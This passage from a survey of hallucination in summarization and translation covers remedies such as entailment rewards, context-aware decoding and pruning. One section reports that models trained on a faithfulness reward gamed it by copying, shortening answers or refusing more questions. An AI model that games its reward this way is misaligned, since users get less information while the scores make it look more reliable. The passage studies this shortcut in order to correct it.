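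$$\sum_i M_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

with $M_i = 0$ for a word in an unsupported link and $M_i = 1$ otherwise. The model still learns from the rest of the reference. On 50 XSum articles, seven judges per summary gave this method an average faithfulness of 46.5%, compared with 37.4% for ordinary training and 39.1% for loss truncation. The mask is crude, however. About 38% of the words that DAE flagged in a test were ones that human annotators had accepted, so it probably hides some legitimate rewording too.

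### Where the remedies land

On Gigaword, loss truncation had a coverage of 79.55%, which is 44% of the way from the third point of the curve to the fourth. The curve there stands at 86.67 + 0.444 × 2.50 = 87.78, and loss truncation scored 87.17. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.14 | −3.8 |
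| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.78 | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.53 | −1.2 |
| Learned selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.70 | +2.5 |
| Oracle choosing among four outputs | 63.55 | 98.00 | 81.13 | +16.9 |

Both remedies beat the baseline, by 3.8 and 3.0 points, but they also copied more. By this test, a plain BART trained on references with the right amount of copying would have done at least as well.

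Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but the baseline lies 3.8 points below the control curve, which complicates that conclusion. The curve rises only about 0.6 points between the baseline's coverage and loss truncation's, so most of the gain came from closing the gap to the curve. One possible reason for the gap is that the baseline was trained on all four kinds of reference, so its output mixes different degrees of copying. Because the curve bends, mixtures fall below it. Taking 70% of headlines from the model that copies most and 30% from the one that copies least would give a coverage of 75.9 and a faithfulness of 84.0, close to the baseline. Sorting the references by coverage may be a decent remedy in itself.

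The sample is also small, at 200 headlines, so a score near 87 has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.4 points, depending on how often the three judges agree. Loss truncation and DAE training are best read as lying on the curve rather than below it. On WikiHow, loss truncation falls below the curve in the paper's plot and DAE training above it, but the paper's tables give inconsistent figures for the baseline. Goyal and Durrett had found that classifiers trained on XSum errors did little better than guessing on CNN/DM errors, which may be why the benefit of DAE training varies between datasets.

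### Picking the least copied summary that passes

Ladhak and colleagues' own remedy chooses among the four models' outputs without changing the models. They further trained FactCC, an automatic check, on the human judgments they had collected for the curve. To avoid testing it on headlines it had learned from, they split the data into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. For each article, the program discards headlines that score below a threshold and keeps the one with the least copying among the rest.

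The selector's output copies less than the baseline and is slightly more faithful. A stricter threshold raised faithfulness to 86.00 but also raised coverage to 68.38, leaving the selector 2.2 points above the curve, slightly less than before. At the strictest setting, coverage rose to 79.92 and the margin fell to about 0.2 points. These margins are again close to the sampling error, and all the settings reuse the same headlines and judgments, so their agreement adds little evidence.

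For a WikiHow passage on reporting who took part in a study, loss truncation produced "Describe people who take part in your study." The selector chose "Describe all participants thoroughly and with care," which uses fewer of the source's words and arguably conveys more of its content. The selected output won't always be more informative, because neither coverage nor faithfulness measures informativeness, and a vague headline in new words could pass the classifier.

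The oracle in the last row of the table uses the human judgments instead of the classifier to pick the most faithful of the four outputs, choosing the least copied if there is a tie. Its 98% means that for nearly every article, at least one of the four ordinary models wrote a headline that the judges accepted, often without much copying.

But nobody could deploy the oracle, since it needs people to judge every candidate. It also uses the same three votes to choose a headline and to score it, so a bad headline that the judges happened to pass counts as a success. Its score doesn't show that a single model could write this well, or that software could learn to choose this well. The selector captured about 2.5 of the oracle's 16.9 points.

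### Changing the decoding instead of the references

The control curve may slope because rewording is hard, or because references with many new words are also the ones that add new facts. Details like "Thursday" in the Microsoft headline lower coverage and are unsupported, so a model trained on the quarter of the data with the least copying sees more examples that teach it to add them.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoid this problem by training a model once and then varying only the decoding. They look for the summary $y$ that maximizes

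$$p(y \mid x) \times \prod_{f} 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}$$

where the product runs over the copied fragments $f$ in the summary. The setting $h$ is the fragment length at which the penalty is one half. With $h = 4$, copying ten words in a row divides a summary's score by about 76, while two separate fragments of five words divide it by about 9. Lowering $h$ forces more rewording, and turning the penalty upside down rewards copying.

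To measure the effect, Dreyer and colleagues combined several kinds of overlap with the source into a score called MINT, which is 0 for a straight copy and approaches 100 for entirely new wording. They ran four BART models at 17 settings in all, with 600 summaries per setting. Three screened crowd workers judged whether the source supported one randomly chosen sentence from each summary, which the paper calls factuality. Two of the models were trained on Multi-News, which pairs clusters of articles with an editor's summary, and they differ in how much of each cluster they could take as input.

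| Training data | MINT, lowest to highest | Faithful sentences | Points lost per 10 points of MINT | Faithful at MINT 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 9.7 to 70.8 | 94.8% to 76.7% | 3.0 | 84.4% |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 26.8 to 76.2 | 82.2% to 53.5% | 5.8 | 68.9% |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 33.6 to 79.7 | 73.5% to 46.5% | 5.9 | 64.4% |
| XSum | 55.8 to 88.3 | 53.7% to 40.7% | 4.0 | 56.7% |

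Faithfulness fell in every model as copying decreased, although the references stayed the same. The penalty may itself cause some of the errors, because it pushes a model away from its most probable wording.

The last column matters more for the question of copying because it compares the models at equal abstraction. Its values are estimated from a straight line through each model's results (extended slightly for XSum), and they differ by up to 28 points. Much of that gap could reflect differences between the articles and the kinds of summary. The two Multi-News models give a cleaner comparison. References written from the full articles often mention things that come after the 500-word cutoff, so the model with the shorter input learns to add material missing from that input, and it is less faithful at every level of abstraction. Copying less does reduce faithfulness, but how much a model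 hallucinates at a given level of copying depends heavily on its training data.

Faithfulness also depends on the model. On XSum, BART and BertSum had almost the same MINT scores, 80.2 and 82.8, but 45.3% of BART's judged sentences were faithful, compared with 36.8% of BertSum's.

Whether readers preferred summaries reworded to copy less depended on the dataset. On CNN/DM, the penalty with $h = 4$ cut density, the average length of copied stretches, from 15.4 to 4.6 words and reduced faithfulness from 91.2% to 87.0%. Readers found the reworded summary more informative in 46.5% of comparisons and the original in 36.5%, with the rest ties. They also slightly favored the reworded summaries for coherence. On XSum, where the summaries were already highly abstractive, most comparisons were ties and the originals had a small lead. On Multi-News, readers found the originals more informative and the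 reworded versions more coherent.

Dreyer and colleagues propose combining faithfulness $F$ and abstraction $A$, measured by MINT, in an adjusted score, $(2F + A)/3$. This helps identify systems that score well on faithfulness by copying. On CNN/DM, the pointer-generator was more faithful than BART, 92.5% to 91.2%, but BART copied less and had the higher adjusted score, 66.4 to 63.5. The weights are a convention, however, and the score can rise even when faithfulness falls sharply. BART's CNN/DM summaries score 66.7 in the ordinary setting and 74.7 under the heaviest penalty on copying, although the share of unfaithful sentences rises from 9% to 23%, a tradeoff few newspaper editors would accept. A curve showing faithfulness at each level of abstraction lets the people affected by the errors choose the tradeoff.

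Later work gives some hope of avoiding the trade-off between faithfulness and abstraction. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports a method that raised faithfulness on 200 XSum examples by a relative 30% while lowering MINT by 7%. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiment, rewarding copying on XSum until MINT fell by 8% raised faithfulness by only 14%. The comparison is rough because the judges and base systems differ, but it suggests that copying does not explain the whole gain. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) reports that its training method raised both faithfulness and abstraction. Its faithfulness scores come from DAE, so human judges still need to confirm the result.

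### The missing test on large language models

No published study appears to have repeated either test on large language models, although doing so is technically feasible. An experimenter could prompt one model for several degrees of rewording, have people judge the results, and plot the curve.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, come closest to answering this question. They collected 2,025 summaries by nine systems of texts ranging from news to meeting transcripts, and had people check every sentence. They then correlated each summary's faithfulness with its share of word sequences that don't appear in the source text. The correlation was −0.24 for two small trained summarizers and −0.14 for four open language models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1 it was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

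That is encouraging, but weaker evidence than a control curve. About 97% of the sentences from those three models were faithful, so faithfulness varied little and any correlation with it would be hard to detect. The researchers also did not control how much the models reworded. A model that made only safe changes would show no trade-off, but it might still make many errors if a user demanded more rewording. All three models are also well out of date.

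Developers still use copying as a remedy. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared six models' answers to 839 questions that came with source texts, and found that the models that copied more hallucinated less. They then prompted models to copy deliberately. The strictest version only selects and reorders source sentences. With it, DeepSeek-V3's score on MiniCheck, an automatic check of support, rose from 56.4 to 75.5. But its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose from 27.5 to 59.1, which suggests less fluent writing. A looser version, with rounds of review and revision, scored 77.1 with a perplexity of 22.6, so heavy copying need not make the text clumsy. The reviewer commented on faithfulness as well as copying, though, so without a comparison at equal levels of copying, we can't tell which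 helped.

*BLooP* (2026) describes a decoding method that steers a language model toward word pairs from the source. It improved faithfulness, and human judges saw no loss of readability. The paper calls the reduction in abstraction modest. However, a Llama model's summaries on CNN/DM used 2.0% of the reference summaries' new words (those not in the source), down from 4.0% without the method.

Human writers show that a summary can be faithful without staying so close to its source. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of recent models and found that the human ones had a more varied vocabulary on all five datasets, followed the source's order less closely and compressed it more. Raters still judged the human summaries more faithful. The measures of vocabulary, order and compression do not track copying directly, so they cannot place either group on a curve of faithfulness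 against copying.

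## Training and decoding that favour the source

Most of the remedies discussed so far clean up a summarizer's training data or choose among its finished summaries. A developer can also make the model follow its source more closely, either by rewarding it for summaries that the source entails or by changing the scores it uses to pick each word. Both methods reduce hallucination, which here again means content that the source does not support. It is harder to tell how much of the reduction comes from copying more or including less information.

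### Rewarding entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, first trained T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, on XSum in the ordinary way. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, an entailment classifier scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more probable. This stage needs articles but no reference summaries, which is an advantage on XSum because most of its references are unfaithful.

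Let $\pi_0$ be the model before this stage and $\pi$ the model in training. A summary $y$ of article $x$ earns

$$R(y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is zero when the classifier assigns probability 1 to the article entailing the summary, and negative otherwise. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and it grows as the probability of $y$ under $\pi$ rises relative to its probability under $\pi_0$. Its average over summaries sampled from $\pi$ is the KL divergence between the two models. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

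Without the penalty, the model could get almost the full reward by copying one sentence, since an article entails each of its own sentences. For the museum article, "Inspectors found water damage in two of its six galleries" would be enough, although it omits the closure, and so would "A museum will close". The classifier does not test whether a statement is important, newly worded or detailed.

A standard calculation shows what the penalty changes. The model that maximizes the average of $R$ is

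$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x) \times P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

Roit and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which give exponents of 4 and 9. In a hypothetical example, the original model writes a certain faulty summary 1,000 times as often as it copies a certain sentence, and the classifier gives the faulty summary a probability of 0.30 and the copy 0.99. The faulty summary is still about 8 times as likely as the copy with an exponent of 4, but the copy is about 46 times as likely as the faulty summary with an exponent of 9. A supported paraphrase that the original model writes a tenth as often as the faulty summary, and that the classifier scores at 0.95, would be the most likely of the three at both settings. The penalty therefore steers training toward supported summaries that the model already had some tendency to write, and favours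 copying mainly when the model had no good paraphrase among its likely outputs.

Training only approximates this optimum, but the result fits what happened to T5-Base, a small model with 220 million parameters. Its reward rose while its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Summaries from the two larger models changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suspect that a large original model gives uninformative or copied summaries a lower probability than a small one does, which makes the penalty more effective.

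### Results at two penalty strengths

For T5-XXL, three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries. Most of their scores have a margin of error of about five points. The other figures come from automatic scoring of the whole test set.

| | Before | Stronger penalty (α = 0.2) | Weaker penalty (α = 0.1) | BBC references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% | |
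| Faithful, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 30.3% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 | |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% | |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 | |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 | |

The two settings also differ in how randomly the model picked its words, so the penalty is not the only cause of the differences. But when Roit and colleagues varied both, weaker penalties still led to more entailment, more coverage, shorter summaries and lower ROUGE scores. Using the classifier as a reward also worked better than using it to filter training data. When Roit and colleagues used it to remove unsupported references from ordinary training, raters found only 31.3% of the resulting summaries faithful.

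Raters were much stricter than the classifier. At the weaker penalty, a majority rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of those had small additions such as a name, number or job. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentions his job. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it used knowledge from outside the article, and training on its scores cannot remove errors it misses.

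Copying explains little of the gain. Coverage rose by six points and density stayed below one. Even on the steepest part of the control curve for Gigaword headlines, a six-point rise in coverage would add only about 4.5 points of faithfulness, whereas the raters' score rose by 29 points. The datasets and the methods of computing coverage differ, but the gap is too wide for those differences to matter much.

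Shorter summaries explain more of the improvement. If errors were spread evenly over the words, cutting a summary from 21.7 words to 17.7 would by itself raise the share of faithful summaries from 27% to about 35%. The model also cut selectively. Roit and colleagues examined 60 articles where the classifier's verdict on the summary changed during training with the stronger penalty, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, for example by shortening "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" to "arrested". In 13, it had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one, for example by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In another 16, it had changed the main claim.

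This successful method relied partly on writing less and being vaguer, two easy ways to lower an error count. Raters still liked the results, but one of their questions asked only whether the summary captured the main idea, and another counted any detail beyond the key information as a fault. A summary could therefore omit a detail that some readers wanted, such as why the police arrested someone, without getting a worse rating on either question. Giving up detail for fewer errors is probably worthwhile on XSum, because so many of the details were unsupported, but it would be less so for a medical summary.

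### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, left the model's weights alone and changed how it picks each token. At every step they ran the model twice, once with the source in its input and once without. Each run gives every candidate token $w$ a raw score, which the model would normally turn into a probability. They combined the two:

$$\text{score}(w) = (1+a)\,s_{\text{with}}(w) - a\,s_{\text{without}}(w) = s_{\text{with}}(w) + a\,\big(s_{\text{with}}(w) - s_{\text{without}}(w)\big)$$

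The second form shows more clearly that a token gains if the source raised its score and loses if the source lowered it, with $a$ setting how strongly. To get probabilities, the program raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

In their example, the source lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question is how many the country has won. LLaMA, an open model trained mostly on older text, answered "Two". Here are invented scores for three candidate tokens:

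| Token | Score with source | Score without | Probability at a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.0 | 4.0 | 60% | 29% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Three | 2.5 | 1.0 | 37% | 61% | 67% | 38% |
| 1978 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 3% | 11% | 24% | 62% |

Ordinary decoding picks "Two", the answer from the model's memory, because it scores 3.0 and "Three" scores 2.5. At $a = 0.5$, the score for "Two" falls to 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the score for "Three" rises to 2.5 + 0.75 = 3.25, so the right answer now scores highest. But the source raised the score for "1978" the most, so that score grows fastest as $a$ increases, and at $a = 2$ it is the highest even though "1978" does not answer the question. The method favors whatever the source makes more likely, including words that don't belong in the sentence, so a high $a$ can lead to clumsy copying.

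Shi and colleagues used $a = 0.5$ for summaries, and all eight of their models improved. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score on FactKB, an automatic check of whether the source supports the summary, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. ROUGE-L also rose, from 25.8 to 31.8 on CNN/DM and from 18.7 to 22.0 on XSum. The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The larger version's FactKB score rose from 90.4 to 93.1 on CNN/DM and from 29.8 to 35.0 on XSum.

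The method helped most where the model's memory conflicted with the source. One test replaces the true answer in the document with a random name, which a faithful model should give as its answer. With $a = 1$, LLaMA did so 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. The method can lower accuracy when the model's memory is right. The larger FLAN-T5 model had seen the unaltered questions in training, and its accuracy on them fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

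Some of the gain on summaries may come from less random word choice, which helps by itself. Where the scores without the source are nearly equal, the formula just multiplies the scores with the source by $1 + a$, and that makes the choice less random. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, compared ordinary decoding strategies for a small Llama model on XSum. Random sampling scored 67.3 on AlignScore, another automatic check, and beam search, which looks for the most probable summary, scored 86.1. On summaries, Shi and colleagues compared their method with random sampling but not with beam search.

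Shi and colleagues also tried other values of $a$ on three datasets. A value of 0.5 gave steady gains on all three, and higher values helped further on tasks where the model's memory conflicts with the source. They did not measure fluency, so their results cannot show whether a high $a$ makes the writing clumsier.

In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a Llama model with one billion parameters. The share of supported sentences rose from 66.7% to 70.1% on XSum and from 71.7% to 75.5% on CNN/DM. ROUGE-L fell from 14.4 to 12.4 on XSum and rose from 18.9 to 20.4 on CNN/DM. MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, fell by less than a point on both, so there was little sign of lost fluency. Neither team measured copying, which would be the most useful measurement to add because the formula raises the scores of words that the source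 suggests.

Harary and colleagues' method targets unsupported words more precisely. They trained a small entailment classifier to judge unfinished sentences, counting a fragment as supported if some sensible ending would make it so. At each step, the classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the source supports the text so far plus a candidate token. If $p$ is below one half, the program adds $\lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, a negative number, to the token's score. Otherwise, the score stays the same, so a word gets no bonus just for appearing in the source.

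With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this method raised the share of supported sentences on XSum from 81.5% to 87.0%, measured with a different classifier from the one that guided the decoding. MAUVE stayed at 91.3 and ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 14.9 to 14.5. On CNN/DM, support rose from 87.9% to 90.8% and ROUGE-L barely changed, which suggests that the summaries lost little content. But Harary and colleagues don't report how long the summaries were or how much they copied from the source, and either could raise the share of supported sentences. Like context-aware decoding, the method also needs access to the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

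### Removing half of a model's weights

Pruning can reduce a model's hallucinations, even though it isn't meant to make the model more faithful. It sets the less important weights to zero so that the model takes less computation to run. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2024), Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues removed half the weights from each of five language models and had the models summarize news, legal contracts and medical trials. One of their two main pruning methods ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the inputs that reach it. Automatic scores of hallucination risk improved significantly in 284 of 300 comparisons.

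People then compared how the original and pruned versions of two models summarised 100 news articles. For each pair of summaries, they could mark one as worse on each criterion.

| Pairs out of 100 in which the summary was worse | Llama-2 7B, original | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hallucination | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More missing information | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
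| More repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Pruning made Llama-2 worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 6.5 to 10.8. The pruned model produced the more severe hallucinations less than half as often as the original, but it also left out important information more often, which nearly cancels the gain.

Chrysostomou and colleagues suspect that pruning removes stored knowledge and so makes the model rely more on the source article. As they pruned more, the summaries shared more two-word sequences with their sources and the risk scores fell, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.97. Each correlation rests on only a few pruning levels. Copying is probably not the whole cause, because in the Llama-2 models overlap with the source fell until about 30% of the weights had been removed, while the risk scores were already improving.

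The study gives reason for caution about all the gains in automatic scores described above. If deleting half of a model improves its score, a higher score is not good evidence that a new method has taught a summarizer to check its claims. Damaged models would be a useful baseline, and a new method should score higher than they do while leaving out less.

### Paying for content as well as support

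Most recent work on training for faithfulness also reports other measures, which makes it easier to see what a gain consists of. Ye and colleagues trained four summarizers on pairs of similar summaries using preference optimization, which makes the better summary in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. They compared the summaries with two imperfect checks and kept only the pairs on which both checks agreed. On XSum, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for a Llama model and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a small DeepSeek model.

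They then had a version of ChatGPT compare the new summaries of 500 articles with those from before this training. It chose the new ones in 51% of comparisons for BART, 42% for Llama and 39% for DeepSeek. The reasons it gave favored more detailed summaries, and the newly trained models had left out some details to avoid mistakes. Ye and colleagues call those details excessive, and a language model may well overvalue length. Even so, the two more modern models gained very little faithfulness and did worse on overall quality. Ye and colleagues did not measure copying, and one of the two checks scores a summary by its similarity to the source, so a model could easily score well on it by copying.

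Other researchers reward summaries for their content. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), a reward for staying on the source's topics made summaries cover fewer of them, while a reward for covering those topics made summaries less precise. Rewarding the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, gave a better balance. *SUMONE* (2026), a summarizer for the stored histories of AI agents, tests whether a model can reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary. The reward adds the share of the reconstruction that is correct to the share of the original that it recovers, then subtracts a penalty for length, because otherwise a long summary that preserved nearly everything would score highest.

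The most thorough test of these side effects comes from a neighboring task, answering questions from retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, start by showing why a faithfulness reward pays for copying even when the model never resorts to copying a whole answer. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, $s_a$ the same share for sentences in the model's own words, and $\rho$ the proportion of sentences it copies. A reward equal to the share of supported sentences is then

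$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In a set of human-labeled answers, 12.2% of reworded sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model that goes from copying nothing to copying everything raises its reward by about ten points, with no improvement in the sentences it words itself.

Training quickly produced this shortcut. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on one set of questions. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

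| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

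The KL penalty, which Roit and colleagues relied on, stopped the extra copying, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Penalizing copying directly was worse because the model then declined most questions. Every row would look like an improvement if we measured only the share of supported sentences.

Pham and colleagues' alternative rewards each sentence separately. A sentence receives a reward only if less than half of it lies in copied runs of five or more words, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Training then compares its reward with the rewards of all other sentences sampled for the same question. A copied or uninformative sentence ranks lowest, even if the rest of its answer is good.

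The tests covered four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences in their own words rose by 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five sets, the share of copied words fell from 28% to 22%, while answers grew from 97 to 109 words. In a blind check of a Llama model's answers, people found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. They preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the old ones in 12.

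This gain remains after checks for copying, length and emptiness, but the available evidence is not enough to show the same for the summarization methods. The copying test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase passes, although near-copies also became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The largest model had nine billion parameters, and nobody seems to have tried the reward on summaries. Because the reward gives no credit for a refusal, the trained models answered more questions that could not be answered from the passages, and on those the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

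## Machine translation: fluent sentences detached from the source

A translator cannot avoid errors by copying the source, because a translation shares few words with it beyond names and numbers, and a sentence left in the original language is itself an error. Leaving out the doubtful parts is also an error, because readers expect a translation to contain everything in the source. The closest equivalent of copying is to translate word for word, which can lose the meaning. The German sentence "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" means that the speaker has understood nothing, but its literal English translation is "I only understand train station".

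Translation researchers usually define hallucination more narrowly than summarization researchers do. In this section, it means output that is largely detached from the source or that repeats itself senselessly. A wrong name or date counts as an ordinary mistranslation, because the system was still translating the source. Hallucinations under this narrower definition are rarer and more severe, so their rates are not comparable with those for summaries.

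### Good English, wrong sentence

In 2017, neural networks were replacing statistical systems, which assemble a translation from phrases found in earlier translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on one type of German–English text at a time, then tested them on that type and on others. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. When trained on medical documents, the neural system scored 39.4 on medical text and 3.9 on legal text, while the statistical system scored 43.5 and 10.2.

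The subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" means "Look around you". Systems trained on other kinds of text translated it as follows:

| Training text | Neural system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| The Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Medicine | A document title, with its reference number | Schaue by dich around. |

Anyone can see that "Schaue by dich around" is a bad translation, but "Take heed of your own souls" looks plausible to a reader who hasn't seen the source. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) found the same contrast on unfamiliar text. The statistical systems' output was mostly adequate, meaning it conveyed the source's content, but not fluent, while the neural output was mostly fluent but not adequate.

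The neural system also omitted more of the source. On news, where it and the statistical system had equal BLEU scores, Koehn and Knowles estimated that it dropped 5.9% of the source's words, compared with 3.5% for the statistical system. One system can therefore both add more and omit more than another.

A small change to the input can also trigger a hallucination. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used a simple search to find such failures in many variants of the neural design. In the most reliable version of the test, the experimenter translates a sentence, adds a common word at the beginning and translates it again. The second translation counts as a hallucination if the first was reasonable and the two have almost nothing in common.

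### Memorized sentences and mismatched pairs

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the sentences that fail this test are ones the model has memorized. They trained ten models on random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and computed, for each pair $i$,

$$\text{mem}(i) = \text{average score on } i \text{ with } i \text{ in training} \;-\; \text{average score on } i \text{ without it}$$

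A high memorization value means that a model translates the sentence well only if it saw the reference translation in training. One such pair repeats "mjam" four times in German and "gobble" four times in English. The researchers added each of 30 common words to the start of the 100 most memorized sentences and of 100 random ones. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences but only one of the random ones. The gap was much smaller, eight memorized sentences against four random ones, when they measured memorization by whether a model reproduced the whole reference exactly.

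Their second experiment tested the effect of bad training data. Collections gathered from the web contain sentence pairs that aren't translations of each other. The researchers added 21,000 such pairs, in four patterns, making up about 12% of the resulting training data. They then read each model's translations of 21 German sentences.

| Mismatched pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | BLEU on an ordinary test |
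|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
| All sentences different | 7 hallucinations | 33.75 |
| Many German sentences, 21 repeated English ones | 9 hallucinations, mostly copies of training sentences | 33.26 |
| 21 repeated German sentences, many English ones | 16 oscillating outputs | 34.03 |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong translations, word for word | 33.89 |

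The last two rows are harsher tests because the 21 German sentences had also appeared in training. One of these sentences was about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future. The model trained with repeated English sentences translated it as a detached hallucination, a fluent sentence unrelated to the source: "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The model trained with repeated German sentences produced an oscillating hallucination, which repeats phrases ("in the past two decades", "in the past"). Translation from English to German showed similar patterns at lower rates.

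The BLEU scores barely changed, and three of the four models trained on bad pairs scored slightly higher than the one trained without them. A developer who looked only at average quality would miss the problem.

### When a model relies on its own words

During training, models continue human-written text, but in use they continue their own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether it contributes to hallucination. They trained German–English systems on medical text and had bilingual speakers judge the output. On medical text, 1% to 2% of translations were hallucinations, compared with 33% to 35% on legal, software, religious and subtitle text. In one hallucination, "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") became "Do not pass it".

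To see why, they measured the probability the model gave to each word of a correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After a bad start, the model would give a sentence from a medicine leaflet about the same probability as the correct translation.

Their remedy, minimum risk training, has the model write several whole translations $\tilde y$ of a source $x$ and reduces

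$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\tilde y} P(\tilde y \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

where $y$ is the reference and $\Delta$ is 1 minus a version of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1. The model therefore practises on its own output. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 33% to 26% for the better of two starting systems, while BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0. On medical text, BLEU stayed at about 59. Exposure bias is part of the explanation, but most of the hallucinations remained.

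In one of their examples, the source is a passage from the Koran that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The original system translated this as "Do not drive or use machines" and the retrained one as "Do not apply to dleugner", which garbles the German for "denier". The judges rated the second translation as slightly less fluent, but Wang and Sennrich prefer it because it is at least an attempt to translate the source, and its failure is visible.

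### Finding hallucinations and translating again

Translation systems hallucinate so rarely on familiar text that researchers must search for examples. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) trained a German–English system and had it translate 1.3 million unseen sentences. Professional translators then checked 3,415 translations that at least one automatic detector had ranked among the most suspicious. Even among these, 60% were correct, 31% had lesser errors and only 9%, or 294, were hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 86 oscillated, 118 were fully detached and 90 kept some link to the source. For example, a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.

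The best detector that needed no reference translation was the model's own confidence, the average log probability of the $L$ words it had written:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

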